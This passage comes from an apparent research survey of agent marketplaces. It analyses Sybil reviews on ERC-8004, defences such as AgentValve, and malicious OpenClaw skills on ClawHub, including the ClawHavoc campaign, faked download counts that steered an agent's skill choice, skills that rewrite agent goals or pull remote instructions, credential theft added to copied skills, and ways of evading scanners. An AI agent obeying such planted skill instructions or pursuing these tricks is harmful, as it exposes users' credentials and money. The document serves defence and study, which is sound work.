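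The last row of the table suggests that these reviewers had different aims on different chains. On Ethereum, they raised scores and concentrated on agents that a buyer might choose, as paid reviewers would. They had rated 26% of all rated agents, but 81% of those with a valid file and a declared service. Removing their feedback lowered the scores of these service agents by a median of 15.9 points.

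Removing the flagged feedback raised scores on BNB Smart Chain. One group of 20 wallets wrote 21,863 records there, about 74% of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in most of them. On Base, 41% of all rated agents had no registration file, so a better score could hardly have brought them customers. The feedback on both chains looks more like the work of a program that rates whatever it finds in the registry than a campaign to promote particular agents. Such a program may have an innocent purpose, such as risk scoring, but its many wallets still look like independent reviewers to anyone who counts them.

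### Could exchange customers look like Sybil identities?

Wallets with the same first funder can have different owners. When people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet, the transfer often comes from an address that the exchange uses for thousands of customers. Those customers' new wallets would all have the same first funder. Tracing funders back through several steps makes the problem worse, because it also adds anyone those customers funded to the group.

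Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as first funders because one contract can serve many unrelated people. They do not mention exchange wallets in the main text or the appendices. An exchange's withdrawal address is usually an ordinary account, so this exclusion would not catch it. This problem may be greatest on Base, where many users plausibly buy their first funds from Coinbase. Repeating the analysis without known exchange addresses would show how much the results depend on them.

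On Base, 770 feedback records included a proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. The codes in 669 of the 770 matched real payments, so at least 612 records both came from flagged reviewers and pointed to a real payment. The owners may have paid themselves, or the reviewers may have copied codes from other people's transactions. Some of the flagged reviewers could also be real customers whose wallets received their first funds from the same platform.

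The method can also miss Sybil identities. On Base, for example, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. The test for shared funders excludes this group because its first funder was a contract, so the researchers found it only by tracing the funding transactions back to the operator.

The behaviour of the largest groups is much stronger evidence than the funding link alone. The group on BNB Smart Chain wrote 6,295 reviews between 20 wallets in a single day, which unrelated exchange customers would not do. That group wrote most of the chain's feedback, so the finding there does not depend on the other flagged reviewers. The figures for Base and Ethereum are less certain, and it is safer to read them as the share of reviewers with a common funder than as the share that cheated.

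### The designers' reply

The ERC-8004 specification warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and its averaging function requires callers to list the reviewers to include. Callers can also select a tag. The specification leaves more complex scoring to services outside the blockchain, and its designers expected some of these services to rate the reviewers.

Counting only reviewers that a buyer agent has reason to trust is a good defense against fake reviews from mass-created wallets. If the agent counts only 20 such reviewers, an attacker can create a million wallets without changing the result. The attacker would have to bribe or impersonate one of the 20.

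A buyer agent new to the market has no such list of reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, services that rate reviewers do not yet exist, and most applications do not filter feedback at all. They found a partial exception in Helixa, which ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. But any outside service that relies on the same feedback inherits its missing evidence and mixed scales. Whoever supplies a popular list of reviewers would also become a gatekeeper.

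### Medians, caps and limits per reviewer

Some repairs only require changing how scores are calculated. Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each tag a fixed unit and range, having the contract enforce the range, and using a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values, for the default summary. The fixed ranges would make most values comparable. Any of these changes would stop one absurd rating from deciding a score.

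A median gives much less protection against an attacker who submits many ratings. Suppose the four honest ratings in the earlier example were all 80. If an attacker adds four ratings of 100, the middle two values are 80 and 100, so the median is 90, the same as the capped mean. A fifth raises the median to 100. Robust statistics protect a score when most of the ratings are honest, but an attacker can remove that majority for a cent when an agent has only two or three ratings.

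Limiting each reviewer's influence is useful because some reviewers rate the same agent many times. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Under such a limit, an attacker has to fund a new wallet for each rating, but one person can still control all the wallets.

### Proof of payment

Requiring proof of payment should make fake reviews more expensive, but only if someone checks the proof. ERC-8004 has an optional field for it but does not verify the contents. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records with a payment proof and 92.6% of those with no evidence, so the field currently does not help distinguish flagged reviewers from others.

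Xiong and colleagues argue that the protocol should check that a payment reached the agent's registered wallet before the date of the review, but today's payment systems would make that difficult. Of the 669 payment codes they traced on Base, 668 led to a single escrow contract, which holds money for many agents and releases it when a job is done. The transfer into escrow does not identify the job, and the addresses that received the money did not match any wallet in the registry. A strict check would therefore have rejected almost every existing payment proof. For the check to work, the escrow service would first have to publish a link between each payment and the agent's registered identity.

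A seller can also pay itself. If it sends $10 from one of its wallets to another, it loses only the transaction fees and any commission. On a platform that takes 5%, the review would cost about $0.50, which is an improvement on $0.0027 but far below the apparent price of $10. Agents that charge nothing couldn't earn a reputation unless the registry accepted some other proof of use.

### Stakes

Another option is to make reviewers put down a deposit, or stake, that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. Suppose a false rating earns the attacker *G*, costs *c* in fees and has a chance *q* of losing a stake *S*. It stops paying when

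*c* + *qS* > *G*.

If disputes catch one false rating in ten, the stake has to be about $7 to deter a false rating that gains $0.70, and about $167 for one that gains $16.74. Few honest customers would lock up $7 to review a service that costs a few cents, so a stake large enough to deter fraud could leave mostly reviewers with something to gain. Someone also has to judge disputes, which is difficult when the work took place in private. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring stakes or weighting reviews by how much the reviewer has paid, but test neither.

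### AgentValve: limiting the loss

AgentValve, a payment protocol by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with dishonest ones at any moment, instead of trying to find out which ratings are honest.

The protocol represents trust as a network. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity, the amount of money the first will risk on the second. A buyer can pay a seller only if the links between them, directly or through other agents, have enough free capacity for the whole payment. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback releases it and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount of the payment. Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer gives no feedback by the deadline, the capacity becomes available again.

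False identities do not help an attacker much here. Suppose honest agents have two links to a dishonest group, each with a capacity of $10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group has to cross one of these links, so at most $20 of honest agents' money can be at risk at one time. The group can create thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust among them, but this does not increase the capacity of the two links.

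Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The permitted loss grew in proportion to the number of identities under two comparison policies, one that added up all positive feedback and one that added up all reported payments, but stayed constant with AgentValve. The constant loss follows directly from AgentValve's design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements that design correctly.

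The guarantee restricts ordinary trade. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. When each payment could use only one path of at most two links, 13 went through. With up to eight paths of ten links, 50 did. Of the other 50, 44 would have failed with any number of paths because the network lacked enough capacity between buyer and seller. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents, every payment went through under the looser limits, but that network had about four times as many links per agent.

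Approving a payment over one direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. That is expensive for a service that charges a few cents per request. Fees on Base are much lower, judging by the cost of feedback there.

AgentValve relies on a set of agents called TrustRoots to provide the first links. Operators choose the TrustRoots, and AgentValve assumes the TrustRoots are honest. A new seller can buy an initial link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. Sybil attackers and honest newcomers therefore both have to pay for every dollar of trust they obtain this way.

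The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment but not losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the seller can use that capacity again. If the buyer also leaves positive feedback, the seller's capacity grows. A buyer could easily miss a failure like the faulty contract summary described earlier, which reads well but mixes up the parties. AgentValve therefore works best for services whose failures are obvious, such as a server that takes the money and returns nothing.

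Dishonest buyers can do damage too, by leaving negative feedback on good work, which destroys capacity that honest agents need. The protocol limits this damage to a multiple of what the buyers have paid honest sellers, at most $9 of capacity for each dollar when paths have up to ten links. Dishonest buyers can also tie up capacity by reserving it again each time the deadline passes, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

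### AgentRank-UC: ranking by use and results

AgentRank-UC keeps a public ranking but bases it on more than ratings. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes it for marketplaces where agents regularly report how often they called other agents and how well the calls went. The method calculates one ranking from use and another from results, then combines them. An agent that gets many calls but performs badly should therefore rank below one that does well on both.

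The calculation resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Part of each agent's rank comes from reported calls, with a weight of *α*, and the rest comes from a share that the operator fixes in advance. If a colluding group starts with a share *v* of the fixed part, its share of the usage ranking cannot exceed

*α* + (1 − *α*)*v*.

This limit is loose. With PageRank's customary damping factor of 0.85 and a group that makes up 10 of 100 equally weighted agents, the limit is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 86.5%. It is still loose when the results ranking is added. If the group has 10% of that ranking and the two rankings count equally, the formula in Krishanamachari and Rajesh guarantees only that the group's final share stays below about 89%. The actual share could be far lower, but the proof does not show that it is.

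The proof also assumes that collusion leaves the results ranking unchanged. But the results come from the callers' own reports, so colluding agents can call each other and report that every task succeeded. To limit this, agents sign their reports, unverified agents count for less, and the marketplace audits between 1% and 5% of the relationships between callers and the agents they call. An audit can compare the number of calls each side reported, but colluding agents will report the same number, so catching them requires stronger evidence, such as a record from secure hardware.

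Krishanamachari and Rajesh report that the method resists this kind of manipulation, based on a simulation with a group of 5 to 10 colluding agents. The colluders called each other often, were mediocre at their tasks, and were slightly slower and riskier than average. But the simulation drew the result of every call from the agent's true ability, so the colluders inflated the number of calls but did not misreport the results. The test therefore left out false reports, which an ERC-8004 reviewer can already file for a fraction of a cent.

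## ClawHub: malicious skills and faked popularity

A bad listing on ClawHub can do more damage than a fake rating on ERC-8004, which usually promotes an agent with no recorded customers. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can have access to its user's files, accounts and passwords. Users run OpenClaw on their own computers and give it jobs through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, and renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 at Anthropic's request. It became OpenClaw days later.

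MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, noted in an investigation of OpenClaw's security that skills run with all of the agent's privileges. Yet at first anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious software, counted 28 malicious skills published on ClawHub from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The security firm Koi had its OpenClaw agent examine every skill in the registry, and a researcher validated each finding. On 1 February, Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

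The listings looked like ordinary, well-documented tools. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. About a third of the listings posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others offered YouTube summaries or stock prices, and 29 had names close to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

Many of the listings had almost the same name. Koi's list includes 29 skills called "youtube-summarize" followed by five random characters. Each extra copy cost the attackers almost nothing. Publishing was free, and criminals rent out the stealing program for $500 to $1,000 a month no matter how many listings lead to it.

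The campaign may include slightly more than the 335 skills Koi counted. Koi left out six other malicious skills because they worked differently, but three of them fetched their harmful program from the same server as the main campaign, so the same people may have published those three.

### Why the counts disagree

The highest count comes from Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security firm Antiy.

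| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Koi's findings so far, as the registry passed 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT published its total eleven days before Koi reached 824, so these figures do not form a rising series. Antiy CERT's count includes skills that ClawHub's operators had already removed. The attackers also kept uploading. The most active account published 354 malicious skills on 31 January and had reached 677 by 5 February.

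Antiy CERT traced the 1,184 malicious skills it counted to twelve accounts, two of which published 1,067 of them (90%). It wrote that the relationships among the attackers needed further analysis. The total therefore covers malicious skills on ClawHub in general, and some may be unrelated to ClawHavoc.

Estimates of the share of bad skills vary even more. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Snyk, another security firm, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%. The firms took their samples at different times and may have set different standards of proof. Koi's count of 824 includes skills that the operators had already removed, so 824 out of 10,700 is not a share of the skills on offer.

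Some later reports add details that the first ones do not support. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but neither figure appears in Koi's or Antiy CERT's report. Tencent also calls the twelve accounts compromised, which would mean that attackers took them over from honest developers, whereas Antiy CERT describes attackers who registered as developers themselves. The difference matters for prevention because stronger login security protects existing accounts but does not stop attackers from registering new ones.

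Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, write that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings to appear above legitimate skills, but neither Koi nor Antiy CERT reported this. ClawHavoc is good evidence that attackers flooded a registry with deceptive listings, but the evidence that they could also have faked the listings' popularity comes from tests by security researchers.

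### A few accounts and one trick

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection for testing detection tools, has the best breakdown of malicious skills on ClawHub. It includes 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts, with deleted ones recovered from the registry's history. Two researchers checked each skill by hand.

Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and 609 (86.6%) delivered a malicious program. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). Only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals or overriding its other instructions. Most attackers used methods familiar from other software registries.

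The researchers' search method probably exaggerates this concentration. They started with skills named in public reports, then looked for others by the same accounts. That search would find many skills from large, known campaigns but could miss a careful attacker with only one. Attacks on the agent itself may also be harder to notice, since they can consist entirely of ordinary-looking sentences.

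Still, the concentration suggests a simple defence, limiting how many skills each account can publish per day. According to Antiy CERT, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. If ClawHub had allowed each account ten new skills a day, those seven could have published at most 70. To publish all 386 that day, the attackers would have needed 39 accounts, all opened a week in advance. A determined group could do that with more planning.

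Steinberger instead added a button that lets signed-in users report a skill. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it, and each user can have up to 20 active reports. Hiding the first 341 skills Koi flagged would take four reports each, or 1,364 in total, which would require at least 69 users. But one person could open four accounts and use them to hide an honest competitor's skill, at least until someone reviews the decision.

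Antiy CERT called the button necessary but far from sufficient. When it published its report, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available and had been downloaded a total of 14,285 times.

### Downloads, installations and victims

Those 14,285 downloads are not a count of victims. A download is one request for a skill's files, and it can come from a user, a program copying the registry or a security researcher. An installation puts the skill where an agent can load it. An execution is one run of the skill, and the same user may run it many times. An execution harms someone only if the skill takes something or does damage. With ClawHavoc, the user usually also had to install the extra program for harm to occur.

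Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, showed that ClawHub's download counts were easy to fake. In late January, a day before the first skill in Antiy CERT's timeline of the attacks, O'Reilly published a test skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help users think like Elon Musk. ClawHub did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, so a simple script could add as many downloads as O'Reilly wanted. The script added over 4,000, and the skill rose to first place.

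The Stack reported that developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the experiment. When they used it, the skill displayed a harmless message saying they had been hacked.

Most of the "4,000+ downloads within a single hour" in MITRE's summary of the test were therefore O'Reilly's own. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, a third-party copy of the listing, shows 4,501 downloads but only 3 installations. The copy dates from after the test, and the two counters may cover different periods, but a gap that large is consistent with a script having made almost all the downloads.

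Coinlive later reported that a skill with the same name as the test skill was a Trojan, a harmful program posing as a useful one, and that it had cost users money. That does not match the harmless skill O'Reilly described to reporters.

### Silverfort's repeat of the test

By March, ClawHub had limited how often one user or internet address could request files, and it counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each. Under that rule, a single address can add 24 downloads a day, so faking 4,000 in a day takes 167 addresses. This would stop a hobbyist with a script, but not a criminal who controls thousands of infected computers.

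Researchers at the security firm Silverfort found that ClawHub's developers had mistakenly left open a way to reach the download counter that bypassed every check. They published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and used the flaw to request more than 20,000 false downloads for it. Within minutes the skill was first in its category.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 executions of the skill in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. The skill sent Silverfort only the user's login name and the computer's network name. Silverfort says it told ClawHub about the flaw on 16 March, and the developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

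The 3,900 executions may have come from far fewer than 3,900 people, because someone who uses a skill for email and calendars may run it several times a day. If every user ran it ten times a day for all six days, 65 users would account for the total. The executions were spread over 50 cities, which suggests at least dozens of users, since a few people are unlikely to have travelled that much.

It is also unclear how many of these users came because of the false downloads, since a useful-sounding Outlook skill might have attracted some anyway. To measure the effect, Silverfort would have had to publish a similar skill with an honest download count and compare the two. O'Reilly's test also lacked this comparison.

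Another large registry, skills.sh, had the same weakness as ClawHub. Li and colleagues report that in February the security firm Mitiga inflated the download count and reputation score of a test skill there.

### Do agents trust the number too?

People who browse ClawHub see each skill's download count. When a user asks an OpenClaw agent to find a skill, the agent searches the registry and chooses from the results by each skill's name, summary and score. Silverfort found in ClawHub's code that the score depends partly on the skill's download count and partly on how well its text matches the request.

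An invented scoring rule shows how this can mislead an agent. Let *m* be the match between the skill and the request, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the number of downloads. The score is

*m* + 0.1 × log₁₀(*d*).

A skill with a match of 0.90 and 1,000 genuine downloads scores 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. A less relevant skill, with a match of 0.80 and 10 downloads, scores 0.90. If its publisher uses fake downloads to raise the count to 20,000, it scores about 1.23 and ranks first. The agent sees only the two totals, so it cannot tell that the extra points came from downloads or that the downloads were fake. A person who sees 20,000 downloads on a skill published the day before has a reason to be suspicious.

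Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked Silverfort's test skill and explained that it had the highest score.

This was a single choice, and if the search returned five suitable skills, an agent choosing at random would have picked Silverfort's one time in five. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence, because a language model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice. The code makes the explanation plausible, but Silverfort did not report what the agent chose when the skill had its true count.

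The 3,900 executions do not settle the question because they include both skills that people picked and any that their agents picked for them. Silverfort showed that false downloads can influence an agent through the score, but not how often they change the agent's choice or whether agents are easier to fool than people.

### Borrowed trust

In June 2026, researchers at the security firm AIR used a different method to reach users. They submitted a skill to an open-source community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, giving users some reason to trust the skill. The researchers then advertised it on Instagram to designers, marketers and other non-technical professionals.

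AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). It collected only email addresses. Li and colleagues write that AIR "obtained control" of the agents, which describes what the method allowed more than what AIR did. The skill sent agents to a web page for instructions, and AIR could rewrite that page at any time. A check of the skill's own files would find nothing wrong.

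The 26,000 figure comes from AIR itself, and it can't be compared with Silverfort's 3,900 because AIR counted agents and Silverfort counted runs. One person may also have several agents. AIR's test provides little evidence about rankings, since an advertisement can bring users straight to a skill they would never have found by browsing.

Real attackers exploited trust in existing skills on a larger scale that summer. They copied skills on skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs, and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had a good number of installations, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect login keys and other credentials and send them elsewhere.

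Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the displayed install counter for one family of these skills passed 1.7 million. The skills were on the registry's trending list on 11 July and were still there on 1 August. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that the figure counts installations rather than unique users, and that Zenity Labs could not say how many people the attack had harmed.

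Automated systems could account for much of the gap between installations and people. The attackers sought credentials from sources including the servers that software teams use to build and test code. These servers may start clean and reinstall everything each time a developer changes the code. A single team doing this 100 times a day would add 3,100 installations in July. Users who installed a skill before the attackers changed it may also have kept the harmless version. Some installations could also be fake, since researchers had easily inflated ClawHub's counters.

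The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, according to Li and colleagues. Copies remained in other repositories and on the computers of people who had installed them, because the registry had no way to recall a skill. The installations are still dangerous, although nobody can work out the number of victims from them.

### The Python experiment

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) reports two controlled field experiments on ordinary software packages written in Python, which found no sign that false popularity works.

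In one experiment, researchers randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed packages and added stars, GitHub's version of a "like", to their pages. Seventy-five received a median of 20 stars from people the researchers knew. The other 25 also received stars from a commercial seller, which brought their median to 69. Over about five months, the researchers found no significant difference in real downloads between the packages given stars and those left alone.

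In the other experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of randomly chosen packages from about 20 to 100. Four months later, they again found no detectable effect on downloads or on activity around the projects.

The size of the manipulation is one likely reason for the contrast with ClawHub. O'Reilly added about 50 times as many false downloads as the Python packages received, and Silverfort added at least 250 times as many. A developer may see little difference between a package with 20 downloads and one with 100, since both are obscure.

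The false downloads on ClawHub also changed the skills' rankings. A skill in first place gets attention from people who never look at the download count. Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether the number of stars itself persuades people, so they deliberately added too few to put a project on GitHub's trending page. Their result therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can gain users by buying a better position.

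The developers who downloaded O'Reilly's skill were people, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that agents chose it for them. This weakens the argument that the Python experiment found nothing because its readers were people. If a high enough count attracts people, the different results can be explained without assuming that agents are more gullible. Shen and colleagues raise the possibility that coding agents are easier to influence, but their experiments did not test it.

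The results may differ partly because the studies count different things as success. O'Reilly's test could count as a success with a handful of downloads. Shen and colleagues looked for a difference between the medians of two groups, where a few extra downloads could easily be lost in normal variation. They acknowledge that their experiments could not detect a single organisation adopting a harmful package, which may be all an attacker needs.

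There is also a selection problem, as with lists of popular MCP servers. A security firm that fakes 20,000 downloads has a story to publish if thousands of executions follow, but probably not if none do. Shen and colleagues published a null result, which makes their study more informative about typical packages, though only at the low counts they tried.

Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which people and agents choose from the same skills, with false downloads added at random to some of them. The researchers would also have to vary the download count and the position separately. The half with agents would need relatively few searches. If an agent picked a skill in 20% of searches when the count was honest and 40% when it was inflated, about 80 independent searches with each count would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

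## ClawHub after the boom: can 65,000 skills be screened?

After the ClawHavoc attacks, ClawHub began scanning every skill automatically. The scanners stop some malware, but they give conflicting results for more than a third of the registry. In the one study that compared them with human judgement, even the most sensitive scanner missed about four in ten of the skills that needed a closer look.

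### What the scanners examine

In February 2026 the OpenClaw project announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, would scan every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal looks for known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation. It also has a language model read the whole skill and summarise what it does. Under the original rules, skills the model judged benign were approved automatically, suspicious ones carried a warning, and malicious ones could not be downloaded. Daily rescans were meant to catch skills that became harmful later. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had faked downloads of a test skill in January, joined the project as its lead security adviser.

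By the spring ClawHub also had two scanners of its own. One used static analysis to search a skill's text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files, without running the code. The other used a language model to look for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions.

In June the project added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that compares a skill's stated purpose with its instructions and requested access. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill described as summarising a user's logs but containing a script that sends them elsewhere, which a virus scanner may not recognise as a threat. ClawScan, an AI agent, now makes the final decision. It reads the scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone cannot block a skill.

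ClawHub has kept changing which scanners it uses. The September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also lists A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and treats VirusTotal as background information. By late November OpenClaw had dropped VirusTotal from the list. The accuracy figures below therefore describe a set of scanners that ClawHub has since changed.

### Five skills that got through

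Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a market-charting site, and led to a program that steals data from Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, more than three months after Koi had described it. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

A third skill evaded the scanners through its size. Its author put a harmful command at the start of a README file and added 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had publicly described this skill in March, yet in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it. A registry can defeat this trick by refusing files that its scanners cannot read. ClawHub later refused compiled Python files, which A.I.G cannot inspect.

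The other two needed no malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told agents to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the products at any time by editing a file on an outside website. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which let the operator buy first at the lowest price.

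OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so its finding does not show how often threats got through.

### A registry that doubled in 91 days

The scanners had to cover a fast-growing number of skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. Xiong and Zhang partly reconstructed the March figure from creation dates and an archive, because the June crawl overwrote most of the earlier data. Publishers created 63% of the June listings in March and April. Growth then slowed, and the registry held 68,096 listings on 14 July.

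Users left little feedback that could help with screening. In June, 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, although the median skill had 515 downloads. Of the skills with readable files, 85.06% contained text that suggested at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or using the network. This share is a better measure of how much there is to check than of how much is dangerous, since a web address in the text could count as evidence of network use.

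Checking the most popular skills first would help only partly. The most-downloaded tenth, about 6,500 skills, received 46.93% of all downloads, so reviewing all of them would still leave more than half of downloads uncovered. Publishers can also fake download counts, as the earlier tests on ClawHub showed.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of scripts, predicted which skills would stay listed until July. None did reliably. Skills with more downloads were more likely to stay across all the June listings, but less likely to stay among those created by 20 March.

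Age probably explains part of this reversal. By July, 1.5% of the listings created by 20 March had disappeared, compared with 3.3% of the newer ones. Newer skills have also had less time to collect downloads, so mixing old and new listings makes a low download count look like a warning sign. Staying listed is weak evidence of safety, because a skill can disappear when ClawHub removes it or when its owner loses interest, and a malicious skill can stay listed if nobody notices it.

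### How often the scanners were right

The June listings included results from VirusTotal, static analysis and ClawHub's language-model scanner. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these as suspicious or malicious, but all three flagged only 446. Their results therefore differed on 23,702 skills, or 38%.

To find out which scanners were right, two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69. A flag meant a definite concern that a person should review, for example about privacy or money, which is a lower bar than malice.

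*Sensitivity* is the share of flag-worthy skills that a scanner flagged. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable skills that it flagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that the two reviewers agreed with.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |

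Using all three scanners together would not help much. The reviewers thought 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged should have been flagged. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that flagging every skill that at least one scanner flags would raise sensitivity to only about 65% and the false-alarm rate to about 31%.

These estimates apply only to the pool of 276 skills from which Xiong and Zhang drew the 180. They needed copies of the exact files on ClawHub, and their archive ended on 20 March. The pool therefore included only skills that had results from all three scanners and matched the archive in every file. Skills added or changed after that date could not be selected, and the scanners may do better or worse on them.

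Xiong and Zhang could not update the archive because the public repository that held ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June. During the study, ClawHub also stopped providing the text of users' comments and provided only their number. Outsiders can still run tests because OpenClaw publishes a dataset of skills and scan results, and its *ClawScan* (2026) makes the screening software available. But the dataset is an edited copy, and researchers now depend on the registry's operator to provide it.

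### Why other studies give different rates

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found a similar lack of overlap between SkillSpector, VirusTotal and static analysis in a 31 May snapshot of 67,453 skills. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75%.

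Koc and colleagues used ClawScan's verdicts as their reference instead of human judgement. ClawScan classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. VirusTotal's figure is much higher than its 25.11% in the human audit, but ClawScan uses VirusTotal's results as input. If VirusTotal misses a piece of malware and ClawScan misses it as a result, the miss is not counted. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are not ground truth.

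The overlap is low partly because the scanners do different jobs. SkillSpector may flag a useful skill for having broad access to a user's accounts. ClawScan rated a Roku television controller suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. Nobody had done anything malicious, but the skill did not properly disclose that it could take commands through Telegram, so a warning was reasonable.

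The criteria for flagging a skill can also change. Earlier in the spring, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reported that VirusTotal had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May the share had fallen to about 8%, more likely because the scanner or its labels changed than because the skills suddenly improved.

Holzbauer and colleagues also took 2,887 cases that two other scanners had flagged and compared each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that many flags are false alarms, but the sample had to exclude ClawHub because its skills had no linked projects. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

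*Beyond Maliciousness* compared two marketplaces with different controls, ClawHub and skillsmp. Its own scans in July and August found signs of malice in 3.6% of 2,362 skills on ClawHub and 6.6% of 3,947 on skillsmp. The gap is poor evidence that ClawHub's screening works better, because the researchers sampled the two sites differently. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% in the first 862 skills and fell when they added more. The paper also describes ClawHub as having no documented mandatory review before publication, but OpenClaw had announced one in June.

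The researchers then read 140 of the skills that their scan had rated benign and found no missed threats. The human audit found that about a quarter of unflagged skills deserved a flag, but its reviewers were looking for anything that needed a person's attention, not just threats. Finding none in 140 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.1%, which at the upper end would mean more than 1,300 threats in a registry of 65,000 skills.

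### The cost of catching more

Suppose 1% of the 65,000 skills are malicious, leaving 650 malicious skills and 64,350 benign ones. A scanner with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* misses 650 × (1 − *s*) malicious skills and wrongly flags 64,350 × *f* benign ones. The table compares two hypothetical scanners, with assumed rates loosely modelled on the language-model scanner and static analysis.

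| | Broad scanner | Narrow scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed sensitivity | 60% | 20% |
| Assumed false-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Malicious skills caught | 390 | 130 |
| Malicious skills missed | 260 | 520 |
| Honest skills wrongly flagged | 12,870 | 3,218 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The broad scanner catches 260 more malicious skills than the narrow one but wrongly flags about 9,650 more benign ones, or 37 for each extra catch. At least 96% of either scanner's flags are wrong. Precision was far higher in the human audit because roughly 39% of the skills in that pool should have been flagged, compared with 1% here. The broad scanner's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.6% for even half of its flags to be correct.

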